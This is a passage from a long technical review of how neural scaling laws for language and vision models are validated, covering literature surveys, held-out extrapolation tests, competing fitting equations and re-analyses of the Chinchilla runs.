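Most of the 51 papers trained only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and 13 trained models with more than 2 billion. Among papers that reported how many data points they used to fit each law, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred and was usually under 50. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond its data a law remains accurate.

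### One question about correctness

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a checklist of 24 questions for researchers to answer when they publish a scaling law. The questions cover the equation and its assumptions, the training of the models, the measurements taken from each run, and the fitting. Li and colleagues also refitted several data sets, and reasonable choices led to very different recommendations, which is a strong reason to report these details.

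Only the last question is about how the researchers judged whether the law was correct, and its suggested answers are extrapolation, confidence intervals and goodness of fit. Only extrapolation tests a forecast. Goodness of fit is by definition measured on the data used to fit the law, and a confidence interval is usually calculated by assuming that the equation is correct.

A paper could therefore answer all 24 questions and still report only in-sample fit. The survey's own completed example comes close to this, since its last answer reports that the researchers evaluated correctness only by comparing their results with those of Kaplan and Hoffmann and their colleagues. The accompanying recommendations include using a wide range of model and data sizes and searching densely over starting points, but not withholding a larger run to test the fit. The checklist is meant to make studies reproducible,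 but a fit that other researchers can reproduce exactly can still give a bad forecast.

### What counts as validated

The survey also records whether each paper's researchers validated their law. Counting its entries gives 25 papers marked yes, 10 marked no, 11 that do not specify, and 5 to which the question does not apply. The table compares some of these marks with the checks in studies described in earlier sections.

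| Study | Validated, according to the survey | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Yes | Compared runs with a trend line, without forecasting a withheld run |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Yes | Predicted withheld runs with up to 128 times the compute |
| Kaplan and colleagues | No | Reported that the size trend held for omitted larger models, without an error figure |
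| Henighan and colleagues | Not specified | Reported almost entirely in-sample results |
| *Scaling Language Models* | No | Compared Gopher with the trend of smaller models and found a deviation |
| Zhai and colleagues | Not specified | Fitted completed runs and withheld none |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Yes | Predicted a withheld series with models up to 1.7 times larger |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Predicted the losses of one small withheld model |
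| Hoffmann and colleagues | Yes | Trained Chinchilla, but did not compare its loss with the forecast |

The survey's yes and no marks do not reliably indicate whether a paper tested a prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who reported errors for much larger runs, and Hestness and colleagues, who reported none, both get a yes. *Scaling Language Models* may have received a no because the survey found no fitting method in the paper. But a comparison in which the large model misses the trend is still a test, and it is more informative than many successful ones.

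*(Mis)Fitting* contradicts itself about Bansal and colleagues. Its table lists their laws as not validated, but its text includes them among researchers who validated theirs with confidence intervals and goodness-of-fit measures. The text puts Ghorbani and colleagues in the same group, although they also made an out-of-sample prediction. According to the survey, most of the other validated papers extrapolate to models "a few orders of magnitude larger" and check whether the results follow the law. The survey records neither the extrapolation factor nor the size of the error, so a paper listed as validated could have missed by 1 per cent or by 10.

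The survey's best-known finding is that a majority of papers do not validate their law "in any meaningful way". That majority is 26 of 51 papers, including five to which the question does not apply. Without those five, 25 of 46 papers count as validated, a slight majority. But the standard for counting as validated is so low that the survey probably overstates how many laws faced a real test. Its description suggests that between a quarter and a half of the 51 papers compared their law with larger models.

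Other entries also need checking against the original papers. The survey prints the joint equation of Kaplan and colleagues with both fractions upside down, which would make the loss rise with more parameters or data. It also lists at most 13 million training images for Zhai and colleagues, who used nearly 3 billion. Such errors hardly affect the totals for code and data sharing, but they make any single entry weak evidence about the study it describes.

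### Two reviews with other aims

Villalobos reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in January 2023 and, unlike Li and colleagues, gave explicit criteria for choosing papers. Each paper had to date from 2015 or later and either report an empirical scaling law, propose a better equation or fitting method, offer a theory, or connect scaling with the inner workings of models. The review listed the fitted laws in a table by task and architecture, with a summary of each paper.

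Its main conclusions concern which equations describe the whole curve and when a law carries over from one task to another. The criteria did not include whether each law had predicted a larger run, and the review draws no general conclusion about this. It describes the equation from Rosenfeld and colleagues as accurately reproducing the measured errors, but does not mention their extrapolation test. The 2015 cut-off also excludes the studies of handwritten digits and medical records in which researchers had checked their curves on larger training sets.

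The review's list of recent surprises includes findings about prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues tested at larger scales and found that the earlier advice on model size was suboptimal. Caballero and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from small-scale data where a trend will break. Both findings suggest that a catalogue of equations and exponents should also record what happened at the next larger scale.

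In 2025, Sengupta and colleagues surveyed scaling-law papers to give practical guidance on applying the laws. For each paper, they recorded the architecture, data, range of sizes, equation and links to any public code. Of the 45 papers that proposed a law, 22 linked to a repository and 18 (40 per cent) shared analysis code, close to the 37 per cent in *(Mis)Fitting*.

Their survey offers only a general judgement about prediction. In an appendix, they state that most of the papers lack validation and recommend confidence intervals or extrapolation to larger scales. But they don't give a count, and none of the tables shows which papers validated their law. In the main text, they describe goodness of fit as a way to validate a curve. Their judgement also isn't independent support for the earlier survey, because about two dozen papers appear in both collections and the appendix on fitting draws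 directly on *(Mis)Fitting*.

The two surveys sometimes disagree about how a paper did its fit. Sengupta and colleagues list the translation study by Ghorbani and colleagues under squared error and a reinforcement learning study under absolute error, while *(Mis)Fitting* lists them the other way round. *(Mis)Fitting* is closer to correct on the translation study, at least, because the penalty used in that study grows roughly in proportion to the error when errors are large.

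### Why researchers stop at the fit

None of the three reviews asked researchers why they had not tested their laws, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork. Cost and secrecy are both well-documented obstacles.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run. A group that has spent its budget on a training grid may be unable to afford a run ten times larger. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of tests at the scale where developers make decisions.

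It does not explain the lack of any test at all. Once a grid of runs exists, researchers can hold out the runs that used the most compute, fit the equation to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out results. This requires no further training, and the fitting takes very little compute. *Skaling* (2026) holds out 112 high-compute runs and refits every competing equation to the lower-compute runs alone.

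Secrecy mainly prevents checks by outsiders. Sengupta and colleagues blame proprietary data sets, undisclosed training settings and private computing infrastructure for the difficulty of verifying results from industry. But a company that keeps its losses private can still leave its largest runs out of the fit and publish the percentage error of the forecast for them. Publication rules do little to encourage this. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) reproduces the author checklist of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The checklist calls for some reasonable way to reproduce the results but does not require code, and even perfect reproducibility would not test the forecast.

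Two further reasons seem likely, though they are inferences. One is that the largest run is the most valuable point in the fit. Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and wants to predict the loss of a sixth with ten times more again. The fifth model accounts for 90 per cent of the compute used so far. If the losses follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, with equal scatter at every scale, leaving out the fifth model makes the standard error of the forecast about 57 per cent larger.

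Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses and test results for 485 published models to study how best to estimate scaling laws. According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), Choshen et al. found that estimates were generally most accurate when based on models close in size to the target. Several small models could sometimes give a better estimate than one large model, because results vary between random seeds. Researchers therefore have a good reason to include their largest run in the final fit, and may never fit the law without it.

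The other likely reason is that a good fit looks like proof. Papers often report R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the fitted line explains. For example, we can sample Curve 1 from the opening section at five points, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from x = 1 to x = 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.994, but its forecast at x = 1,000 is 19 per cent too low.

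R² is high here because the loss falls steadily, and almost any falling line accounts for most of that fall. The residuals, the differences between measured and fitted values, are more revealing. The points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which suggests that the fitted formula lacks a constant term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, recommends looking for such patterns. But the residuals here are at most 0.6 per cent of the loss, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide the pattern.

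### What an in-sample fit can support

In-sample fits are reasonable for some purposes, since not every scaling law is a forecast. Choshen and colleagues describe scaling laws as an efficient way to compare optimizers, data sets and architectures. A curve through several runs smooths out some of the noise and lets researchers make comparisons at sizes that nobody trained exactly. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the ratio of width to depth changes the loss by only a few per cent describes models that they trained, so it does not have to be tested on a larger one.

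Such comparisons are fair only if the researchers tuned each design equally well, which is hard with small models. Lourie and colleagues searched at random over training settings such as the learning rate. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. The fitted points showed no scaling law when the researchers tried 4 settings at each scale, and they gave an accurate one only when the researchers tried 256. A small difference between two lightly tuned architectures may therefore reflect luck in the search.

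Comparing exponents from different papers is even riskier. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls scaling laws partly "investigator-specific", because trends on the same task can differ when other parts of the experiment change. A descriptive comparison also applies only to the scales in the data. In the translation study by Bansal and colleagues, the curves of two architectures cross at about 9 million sentence pairs. A fit to data from only the first 5 million pairs would have described that range correctly but led to the wrong choice of architecture for a project beyond the crossing point.

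Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validated their methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. The largest models could therefore serve as an independent test, unlike the held-out runs in the Hoffmann study. They also warn that small errors compound when losses are extrapolated, and put more trust in qualitative conclusions about how a design behaves as it grows.

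The defence is strongest for the final refit, because once a test is over there is no reason to ignore the most informative runs. In the five-model example, adding the largest one cuts the standard error by about 36 per cent. The test measures how well the equation and fitting method predict, and the refit applies the same method to better data. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports constants fitted to all six model scales, alongside the results of predicting the largest scale from the smaller ones. A further check leaves out each of the four middle scales in turn, but this tests only interpolation, because the smallest and largest models always stay in the fit.

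A refit is only as credible as the test that preceded it. A test error of 1 per cent at ten times the fitted compute is weak evidence about a run at 200 times that compute. If the researchers changed the equation after seeing the test result, they need to test the new equation. If they never ran a test, calling the published curve a "final refit" does not make it more credible.

In-sample error is also a poor basis for choosing between equations. *Practical Scaling Laws* points out that its own equation fits the runs used for fitting better than a simpler rival does because it has three more free constants. It therefore also reports errors on withheld high-compute and high-data runs. Even when the number of constants is fixed, the exponent that fits best in-sample can give worse predictions.

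Fitting the curve to only the best models at each level of compute, as researchers often do, can mislead in a similar way. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) picked the best tabular models by their scores on up to 20 data sets, then scored them on another data set not used in the selection. It concluded that low fitting error alone does not make a scaling law reliable.

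The defence also does not cover advice about compute budgets beyond the grid. Kaplan and colleagues' rule that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, describes the budgets they measured but is a forecast when applied to GPT-3. The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for models of a trillion parameters or more are also forecasts, since the largest model in their grid had 16 billion.

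## Tests of fitted curves on larger held-out runs

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge every scaling law by its error on larger runs left out of the fit. They also released a benchmark of learning curves for comparing equations, and other groups have since used it or assembled larger collections. The held-out errors these groups report range from well under 1 per cent to more than 30 per cent, and the choice of runs to hold out affects the error about as much as the choice of equation.

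### The exponent that fits and the exponent that predicts

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' main example is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 110 million parameters. They pretrained it on JFT-300M and measured its ten-shot error on ImageNet. Their scale variable x was the number of images seen in training, including repeats, because a repeated image helped about as much as a new one until the network began to overfit.

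Up to 500 million images, the errors lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The researchers fitted five curves to them, each a power law plus a constant, with exponents fixed at values from 0.24 to 0.40 and the other two constants fitted. The five curves almost coincided over the measured range. The exponent 0.24 fitted the measured points best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions between 1 and 2 billion images. Halving the reducible error takes about 18 times as many images with an exponent of 0.24 and fewer than 6 times as many with 0.40. The steeper exponent goes with a higher floor, as with Curves 1 and 2 in the opening section, so the best-fitting curve predicted errors that were too low for long training runs.

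Alabdulmohsin et al. observed that earlier work had often skipped extrapolation tests, though three of the papers they cite (Mukherjee et al., Figueroa et al. and Rosenfeld et al.) had included one.

### Four equations

They compared four equations. In the report's notation, with L for either a loss or an error rate, these are:

- M1: L = b·x^(-c)
- M2: L = E + b·x^(-c)
- M3: L = b·(1/x + g)^c
- M4: (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = b·x^(-c)

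M1 is the pure power law, and M2 adds the irreducible loss. M3, which Bansal and colleagues used for translation, levels off at b·g^c. M4 was new. L₀ is the loss of random guessing, which the researchers calculated in advance instead of fitting.

They designed M4 because M2 goes wrong when the data includes small training sets. They showed this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on artificial data in 100 dimensions. A plane divided the points into two classes, and they flipped 20 per cent of the labels, so the lowest possible error was 20 per cent. As the training set grew, the error first stayed near the level of random guessing, then fell quickly, and only then followed a power law towards 20 per cent. M2 recovered the power law only when they discarded all the measurements from before that last stage, while M4 worked with every cut-off they tried.

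The derivation of M4 has three steps.

1. The curve should run from L₀ at tiny scales to E at huge ones. A weighted average does this: L = (w·L₀ + E)/(1 + w), where the weight w is large when x is small and shrinks towards zero as x grows.
2. At large scales the excess loss should follow a power law, so set w = b·x^(-c). Rearranging gives (L − E)/(L₀ − L) = b·x^(-c). Once L is close to E, the denominator hardly changes, and L − E falls as x^(-c).
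3. The equation should include M2 as a special case. Raising the denominator to a fitted power a achieves this, because a = 0 gives M2 and a = 1 gives the weighted average.

For most values of a, however, no simple formula gives L for a chosen x, so the analyst has to solve the equation numerically. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) lists this as a limitation of M4.

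### Results on the benchmark

The researchers split each learning curve at half its largest x, fitted the lower part and used the fit to predict the upper part. They measured the error as the root mean square of (log predicted loss − log measured loss). A value of 0.01 means that predictions typically miss by about 1 per cent, whether the loss is large or small.

The image tasks used two ResNets, two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which are image networks built from fully connected layers. Combining these six networks with four image-classification tests and three numbers of labelled examples per class (5, 10 and 25) gave 72 tasks. M4 had the lowest error on more than 70 per cent of them.

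For translation, they took five learning curves from the study by Bansal and colleagues, fitted them on the data up to 256 million sentence pairs, and predicted the loss at 512 million. The table gives the errors for four of the models.

| Translation model | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.26 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.17 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
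| 6 encoder and 28 decoder layers | 0.23 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.012 |

The pure power law's predictions were off by roughly a fifth at only twice the data, because the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes and these curves flatten. M3's predictions were off by 2 to 9 per cent, even though Bansal and colleagues had chosen M3 for these same curves.

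The equations' errors were closer together on language. For five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, M2, M3 and M4 all had errors of about 0.5 per cent or less, and M1 had errors of 1.5 to 2.3 per cent. The last ten tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of language tests, and used a single model with 262 million parameters. M3 and M4 tied for best on these tasks, and no equation had an error of much more than 3 per cent.

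M4 also gave larger exponents for the image networks than the other equations did. Larger networks had larger exponents within each image family, but in the language models the exponent fell slightly as size increased. These exponents are less certain than the predictions, because a curve with the wrong exponent can still predict accurately at twice the data.

### The limits of a twofold test

The benchmark generally tests extrapolation by a factor of two at most. Such a test can expose a badly wrong equation, such as M1 for translation, but it can hardly distinguish two plausible floors. Curves 1 and 2 from the opening section, for example, still differ by less than 1 per cent at x = 20, twice the largest measured scale.

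The evidence is also weaker than the number of tasks suggests. The 72 image tasks use only six networks, and a network's scores with 5, 10 and 25 examples tend to rise and fall together. Each translation model has one held-out point and no repeated runs, so the difference between 0.012 and 0.013 in the last row is not meaningful.

In the ViT-B/16 example, the researchers identified 0.40 as the better exponent by looking at the errors between 1 and 2 billion images, so that range can no longer serve as an independent test. The same is true of the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to choose their Huber threshold. Testing whether 0.40 predicts well would require a run at, say, 4 billion images. A clean procedure needs three groups of runs, as in the study by Lourie and colleagues. The comparison of M1 to M4 avoids this problem because the constants came only from the lower half of each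 curve.

### Power laws with breaks

M1 to M4 all assume that the loss never rises with scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible equation that joins several power laws smoothly. Astrophysicists already used the same form. With one break it is:

L = E + b·x^(-c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁·f)

The bracket is close to 1 when x is well below d, so the excess loss falls with exponent c₀. When x is well above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(-c₁), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets the width of the transition, and small values give a sharp bend. Each further break multiplies the expression by another bracket with three more constants. A curve with one break has six constants, compared with three for M2. Because c₁ can be negative, the equation can also describe double descent, in which test error rises for a while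 as scale grows and then falls again.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the equation can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so a close fit is not evidence for it. On the benchmark's held-out points, the equation had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 image tasks, compared with 10 for M4, and on 15 of the 20 language and translation tasks. The table shows some of the errors.

| Task | M2 | M3 | M4 | Broken power law |
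|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 examples, larger ResNet | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, 10 examples, ViT-B/16 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Caltech101 images, 25 examples, smaller Mixer | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| Translation, 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.038 | 0.089 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Translation, decoder-only model | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

A flexible equation carries a risk. When the broken power law lost, it sometimes lost by a wide margin, as in the third row, where its error was more than twice that of the pure power law. The last row gives the decoder-only model's errors, which are missing from the earlier study because it printed the standard translation model's errors twice, probably by mistake. M4's translation errors also differ between the two papers, in one case by a factor of two, and neither paper explains why.

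The comparison does not isolate the effect of the equation, because the teams fitted their curves differently. Caballero and colleagues fitted the broken power law by nonlinear least squares, with starting values from a grid search. They took the results for M1 to M4 from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who had used another method. On 57 of the 72 image tasks, M1 and M2 have exactly the same error, so M2's fitted floor must have been practically zero. The guessing plateau partly explains this, because it makes a curve steepen on logarithmic axes, whereas a floor makes it flatten. The method used to fit M2 probably contributed. It measured errors in log(L − E), where the same scatter in L produces smaller errors when E is small, which favours low floors. Some of the broken power law's lead over M2 may therefore come from the fitting.

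Choosing the number of breaks by checking predictions against the test points could mean that those points no longer provide an independent test. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few of the points available for fitting and choosing the number of breaks that predicts them best, without using the test points. The ViT-B/16 example lacked this three-group procedure.

They also report longer extrapolations, some beyond a factor of ten and one set beyond a factor of 100,000. In one group, they fitted curves to GPT-3's scores on several tasks at seven model sizes and predicted the scores at the eighth and largest size. But they selected tasks with little random variation, and say that many others would need considerably more than seven points. These examples show that a long extrapolation can succeed, but not how often.

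### Why no fit can foresee a distant bend

In the formula, a break affects the curve only near and above its position. Suppose that a sharp break, with c₁ = 1 and f = 0.1, lies at twice the scale of the largest run. At the largest run it lowers the excess loss by about 0.01 per cent, far less than the variation between repeated runs, so no fitting method can recover d from the data. At 20 times the scale of the largest run, the break lowers the excess loss to a tenth of the value extrapolated from the earlier trend. A wide break is easier to detect because, with f = 1, it would already lower the excess loss at the largest run by a third.

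Caballero and colleagues found the same limit in practice when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each data size. The error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included points up to at least 720 examples, well past where the steeper fall began. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415 examples. They conclude that there is currently no way to predict what follows a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

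When the data contains no clear break, the fitted position of a break can be meaningless. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, fitted a curve with one break to results on each of two robotics data sets. The break came at a compute of about 3×10^19 on one and about 3×10^36 on the other. In the second fit, the extra constants only bend the curve slightly across the measured range, so the break does not predict a transition.

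### Several quantities at once

The broken power law has a single scale variable. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to several, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. For model size and data with one break, the basic unit is:

K = b·N^(-p₀)·D^(-q₀)·(1 + (N^(p₁)·D^(q₁)/d)^(1/f))^(-f)

The break occurs where N^(p₁)·D^(q₁) = d, so the model size at which the curve bends depends on the amount of data. The full equation combines many such units. Some describe the limit that each resource imposes on its own, and others describe overfitting or too high a learning rate. Other constants cap the loss at the level of random guessing.

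The full equation had the lowest held-out error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of the equations it was compared with were simplified versions of it. The only others were the additive equation of Rosenfeld, Hoffmann and their colleagues, and a variant of that equation for repeated data. Neither had the lowest error on any task. The variant missed by more than 20 per cent on images, which is unsurprising because it was designed for language-model loss and has no guessing plateau.

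The comparison on Hoffmann and colleagues' own training runs is more informative. The additive equation had an error of 0.017 and the full unified equation 0.004. A simplified version of the unified equation, which keeps only the breaks and a floor, also had an error of about 0.004. Most of the improvement on these runs therefore came from letting model size and data interact, not from the more elaborate parts.

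Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks using validation runs at the outer edge of the fitted range, which is again sound. But they found that predicting beyond a break still requires fitted runs close to it in the space of all the variables.

### Which runs to put into the fit

Choshen and colleagues varied the runs while keeping the equation fixed. For each family of published language models, they left out all models of the largest size and fitted the additive equation to the smaller ones. They then measured the average relative error on the largest model at several points late in its training.

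Their lowest errors were typically about 4 per cent. They consider this good enough for many decisions, because they found no widely adopted model change that was justified by a smaller gain, and because repeated runs with different random seeds differed by up to 3.5 per cent. Assuming that the largest model will only match the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 per cent.

However, a 4 per cent error is large for planning a compute budget. A 4 per cent change in loss at Chinchilla's budget corresponds to changing compute by a factor of 6 to 12, depending on whether the loss rises or falls, according to the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues. The predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was only 3 per cent. A law with this much error may be good enough to identify a much better data set, especially if its errors for both candidates are in the same direction,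 but it cannot be used to determine the best split between parameters and tokens.

The most useful practical finding, from Choshen and colleagues, is that forecasts improve considerably when the fit includes checkpoints from partway through training rather than only the end of each run. The learning rate has not yet come down at those checkpoints, which biases their losses, but the extra data apparently outweighed the bias. The exception was the start of training, where losses are erratic. For Pythia and OPT, another openly released family, errors exceeded 15 per cent even when the fit included all the smaller models. Dropping the first 10 billion tokens of every run reduced the errors to between 4 and 10 per cent.

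Including larger models in the fit generally improved predictions, but the effect was weak and irregular. In the Pythia family, predictions were reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit. One unusual model could reduce accuracy more than a long extrapolation could. Adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made some predictions worse, and cross-validation among the smaller models did not reveal the problem. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend using at least five models of different sizes, so that no single model dominates the fit.

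They also tried to save compute by taking the constants for model size from an earlier study and training just one model in the new family. This worked very well for OLMo, another open family, where checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 per cent. It failed for OPT, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 per cent when made from a model of 8.7 billion parameters (an extrapolation factor of about 20), by 25 per cent from one of 13 billion (about 13) and by 15 per cent from one of 30 billion (about 6). A safer method, though it takes more compute, is to train the target model itself for about 30 per cent of the planned run and extrapolate only in the number of training tokens.

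### Larger models, more data or both

"Larger" can mean more parameters, more tokens or both, and an equation may handle one better than another. *Skaling* reports each case separately. It adds one constant, k, to the additive equation:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the additive equation. Any other value makes the benefit of more data depend on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' older equation. The additive equation was accurate in the middle of the training grid but off by several per cent in the corners, where a large model had little data or a small one had a lot.

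The study used two grids. The Farseer grid, from an earlier project, has 404 combinations of model size and data, with models up to 6.4 billion parameters. Meta's own grid has 134, with models up to 4.9 billion. The third equation compared, also called Farseer, lets the exponents change with model size. The researchers fitted all three equations with the same optimizer, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2022 comparisons. The table shows average errors in per cent.

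| Grid and equation | Inside the range | Larger N | Larger D | Far beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid: additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer grid: Farseer | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Farseer grid: Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Meta grid: additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Meta grid: Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Meta grid: Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

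On both grids, all three equations extrapolated less accurately to more data than to larger models. A study that holds out only its largest models may therefore understate the error for long training runs. The additive equation's error on Meta's grid rose from 0.8 per cent inside the fitted range to 5.2 per cent far beyond it, so a random sample of held-out runs would have understated the error of extrapolation.

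Skaling did best in every column, but its advantage is least certain in the last column. On the Farseer grid, the three equations are almost tied far beyond the data. The large gap on Meta's grid comes from three runs at roughly ten times the highest compute in the grid. The researchers repeated each fit on five subsets of the training data but tested on the same far runs each time, so the reported spread does not show how much of the gap could be due to chance in those three runs.

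They also fitted the equations only to low-compute runs, either small models trained on varying amounts of data or models of varying size trained on little data. On the Farseer grid, these runs used about a tenth of the full grid's compute. Far beyond the fitted data, the additive equation missed by 9.8 per cent on the Farseer grid and 14.6 per cent on Meta's, while Skaling missed by 1.5 and 1.2 per cent. Skaling's error on the far Farseer runs was lower than when it was fitted to the full grid (1.5 against 2.3 per cent), which also suggests that a handful of far runs gives only a rough ranking.

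*Practical Scaling Laws* also separates compute from data, on nine collections of runs. One test withholds roughly the 10 per cent of runs with the most compute, and the other withholds those with the most unique data. The equation it proposes is:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

T is the number of examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The outer part is the weighted average that M4 started from, with h in place of w. The last term of h raises the loss when a model is too large for its data.

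This equation had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. All the equations were refitted by the same procedure. Absolute errors varied far more between collections of runs than between good equations. In the high-compute test, the additive equation missed by 2 to 10 per cent on five published sets of language-model runs, but by 16 to 33 per cent on four new experiments where models saw the same examples many times. It was not designed for repeated data, and its fit to single-pass runs would not have revealed the failure.

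M4 did worse than the additive equation on most of these collections in the high-compute test, with errors of 7 to 12 per cent on the five language sets. M4 has no term for model size, so it cannot describe runs in which both model size and data change. This is consistent with its success in 2022, when each curve varied a single quantity.

### When more constants make forecasts worse

Every new equation so far has more constants than the one it replaces, which can make predictions worse when there are few runs to fit. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, fitted three equations to the LAMBADA losses of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and used them to predict the losses of the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

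| Equation | Error on the fitted models | Error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law, two constants | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Power law plus a constant, three constants | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Expansion with five terms | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The five-term equation gave the worst forecasts, although it did best in the first column. Five model sizes provided almost no more information than was needed to fit five terms, so small errors in the data caused large errors in the forecast. Even the best equation had twice as much error on the larger models as on the fitted ones. On a second version of Pythia, trained on text without duplicates, its held-out error was 10.2 per cent, so the 5.9 per cent was partly luck. Zhao and Ren advise widening the range of model sizes in the fit, because extra runs within a narrow range do little to separate the constants.

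New studies still often give in-sample error the most prominence. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the additive equation to repeated and paraphrased text. Their table of fitted constants lists in-sample errors of 0.043 for single-pass runs, 0.035 for repetition and 0.024 for paraphrases. They also checked the equation on held-out model sizes, but none of their models exceeded 600 million parameters. They therefore extrapolated by a factor of at least 11 in model size when they advised that paraphrasing is ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

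Zhao and Ren also examined 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They fitted the additive equation to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and predicted the 24 larger ones with an average error of 1.96 per cent. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* and *Practical Scaling Laws* held out different parts of the same study's data and obtained errors of 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. All three groups thus found that the equation predicts moderately larger runs in this data to within about 2 per cent, which corresponds to roughly a threefold error in compute at Chinchilla's budget.

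Zhao and Ren then removed 16 small-model runs with a loss above 3.15, reasoning that they had been too short. The forecast error fell to 1.34 per cent, but only because they applied the same filter to the test runs, which removed one of the 24. With that run included, the error was 2.34 per cent, worse than before the trimming. The averages imply that the trimmed fit missed that run by about 25 per cent and the untrimmed fit by about 3 per cent. Excluding failed or very short runs can be reasonable, but a forecaster cannot use a future run's loss, which is still unknown, to decide which forecasts count.

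Accurate forecasts of loss also do not guarantee a good estimate of the best model size. The untrimmed fit, which had a 2 per cent error, implies that the best model size grows as C^0.67. The trimmed fit gives C^0.56, and a fit to the low-loss runs of all sizes gives C^0.48.

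## Re-analyses of the Kaplan and Chinchilla results

Zhao and Ren's conflicting exponents all came from DeepMind's Chinchilla runs. Other researchers have checked whether OpenAI and DeepMind analysed their own runs correctly in the two original language-model studies, and found serious problems in both. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early, which made the published equation inaccurate. OpenAI's way of counting compute and some poorly chosen training settings explain most of the gap between its exponent of 0.73 and DeepMind's 0.50.

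### Recovering the Chinchilla runs from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their losses, but one of their figures plots runs as dots by compute and model size, with colour showing the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's position and colour as text, and read the values from that text. The colour scale has only 256 steps between losses of 2 and 5, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so they had to assume that the centre of each label marked its value. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

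They then repeated Approach 3 with the same Huber threshold and grid of starting points, leaving out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter. The table compares their constants with the published ones, both as printed and as given more precisely in comments in the paper's source file. Standard errors are in brackets. The last three rows are calculated from the constants, and the last two use Gopher's compute budget.

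| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best N grows as | C^0.45 | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best N | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 94 | 59 | 18 |

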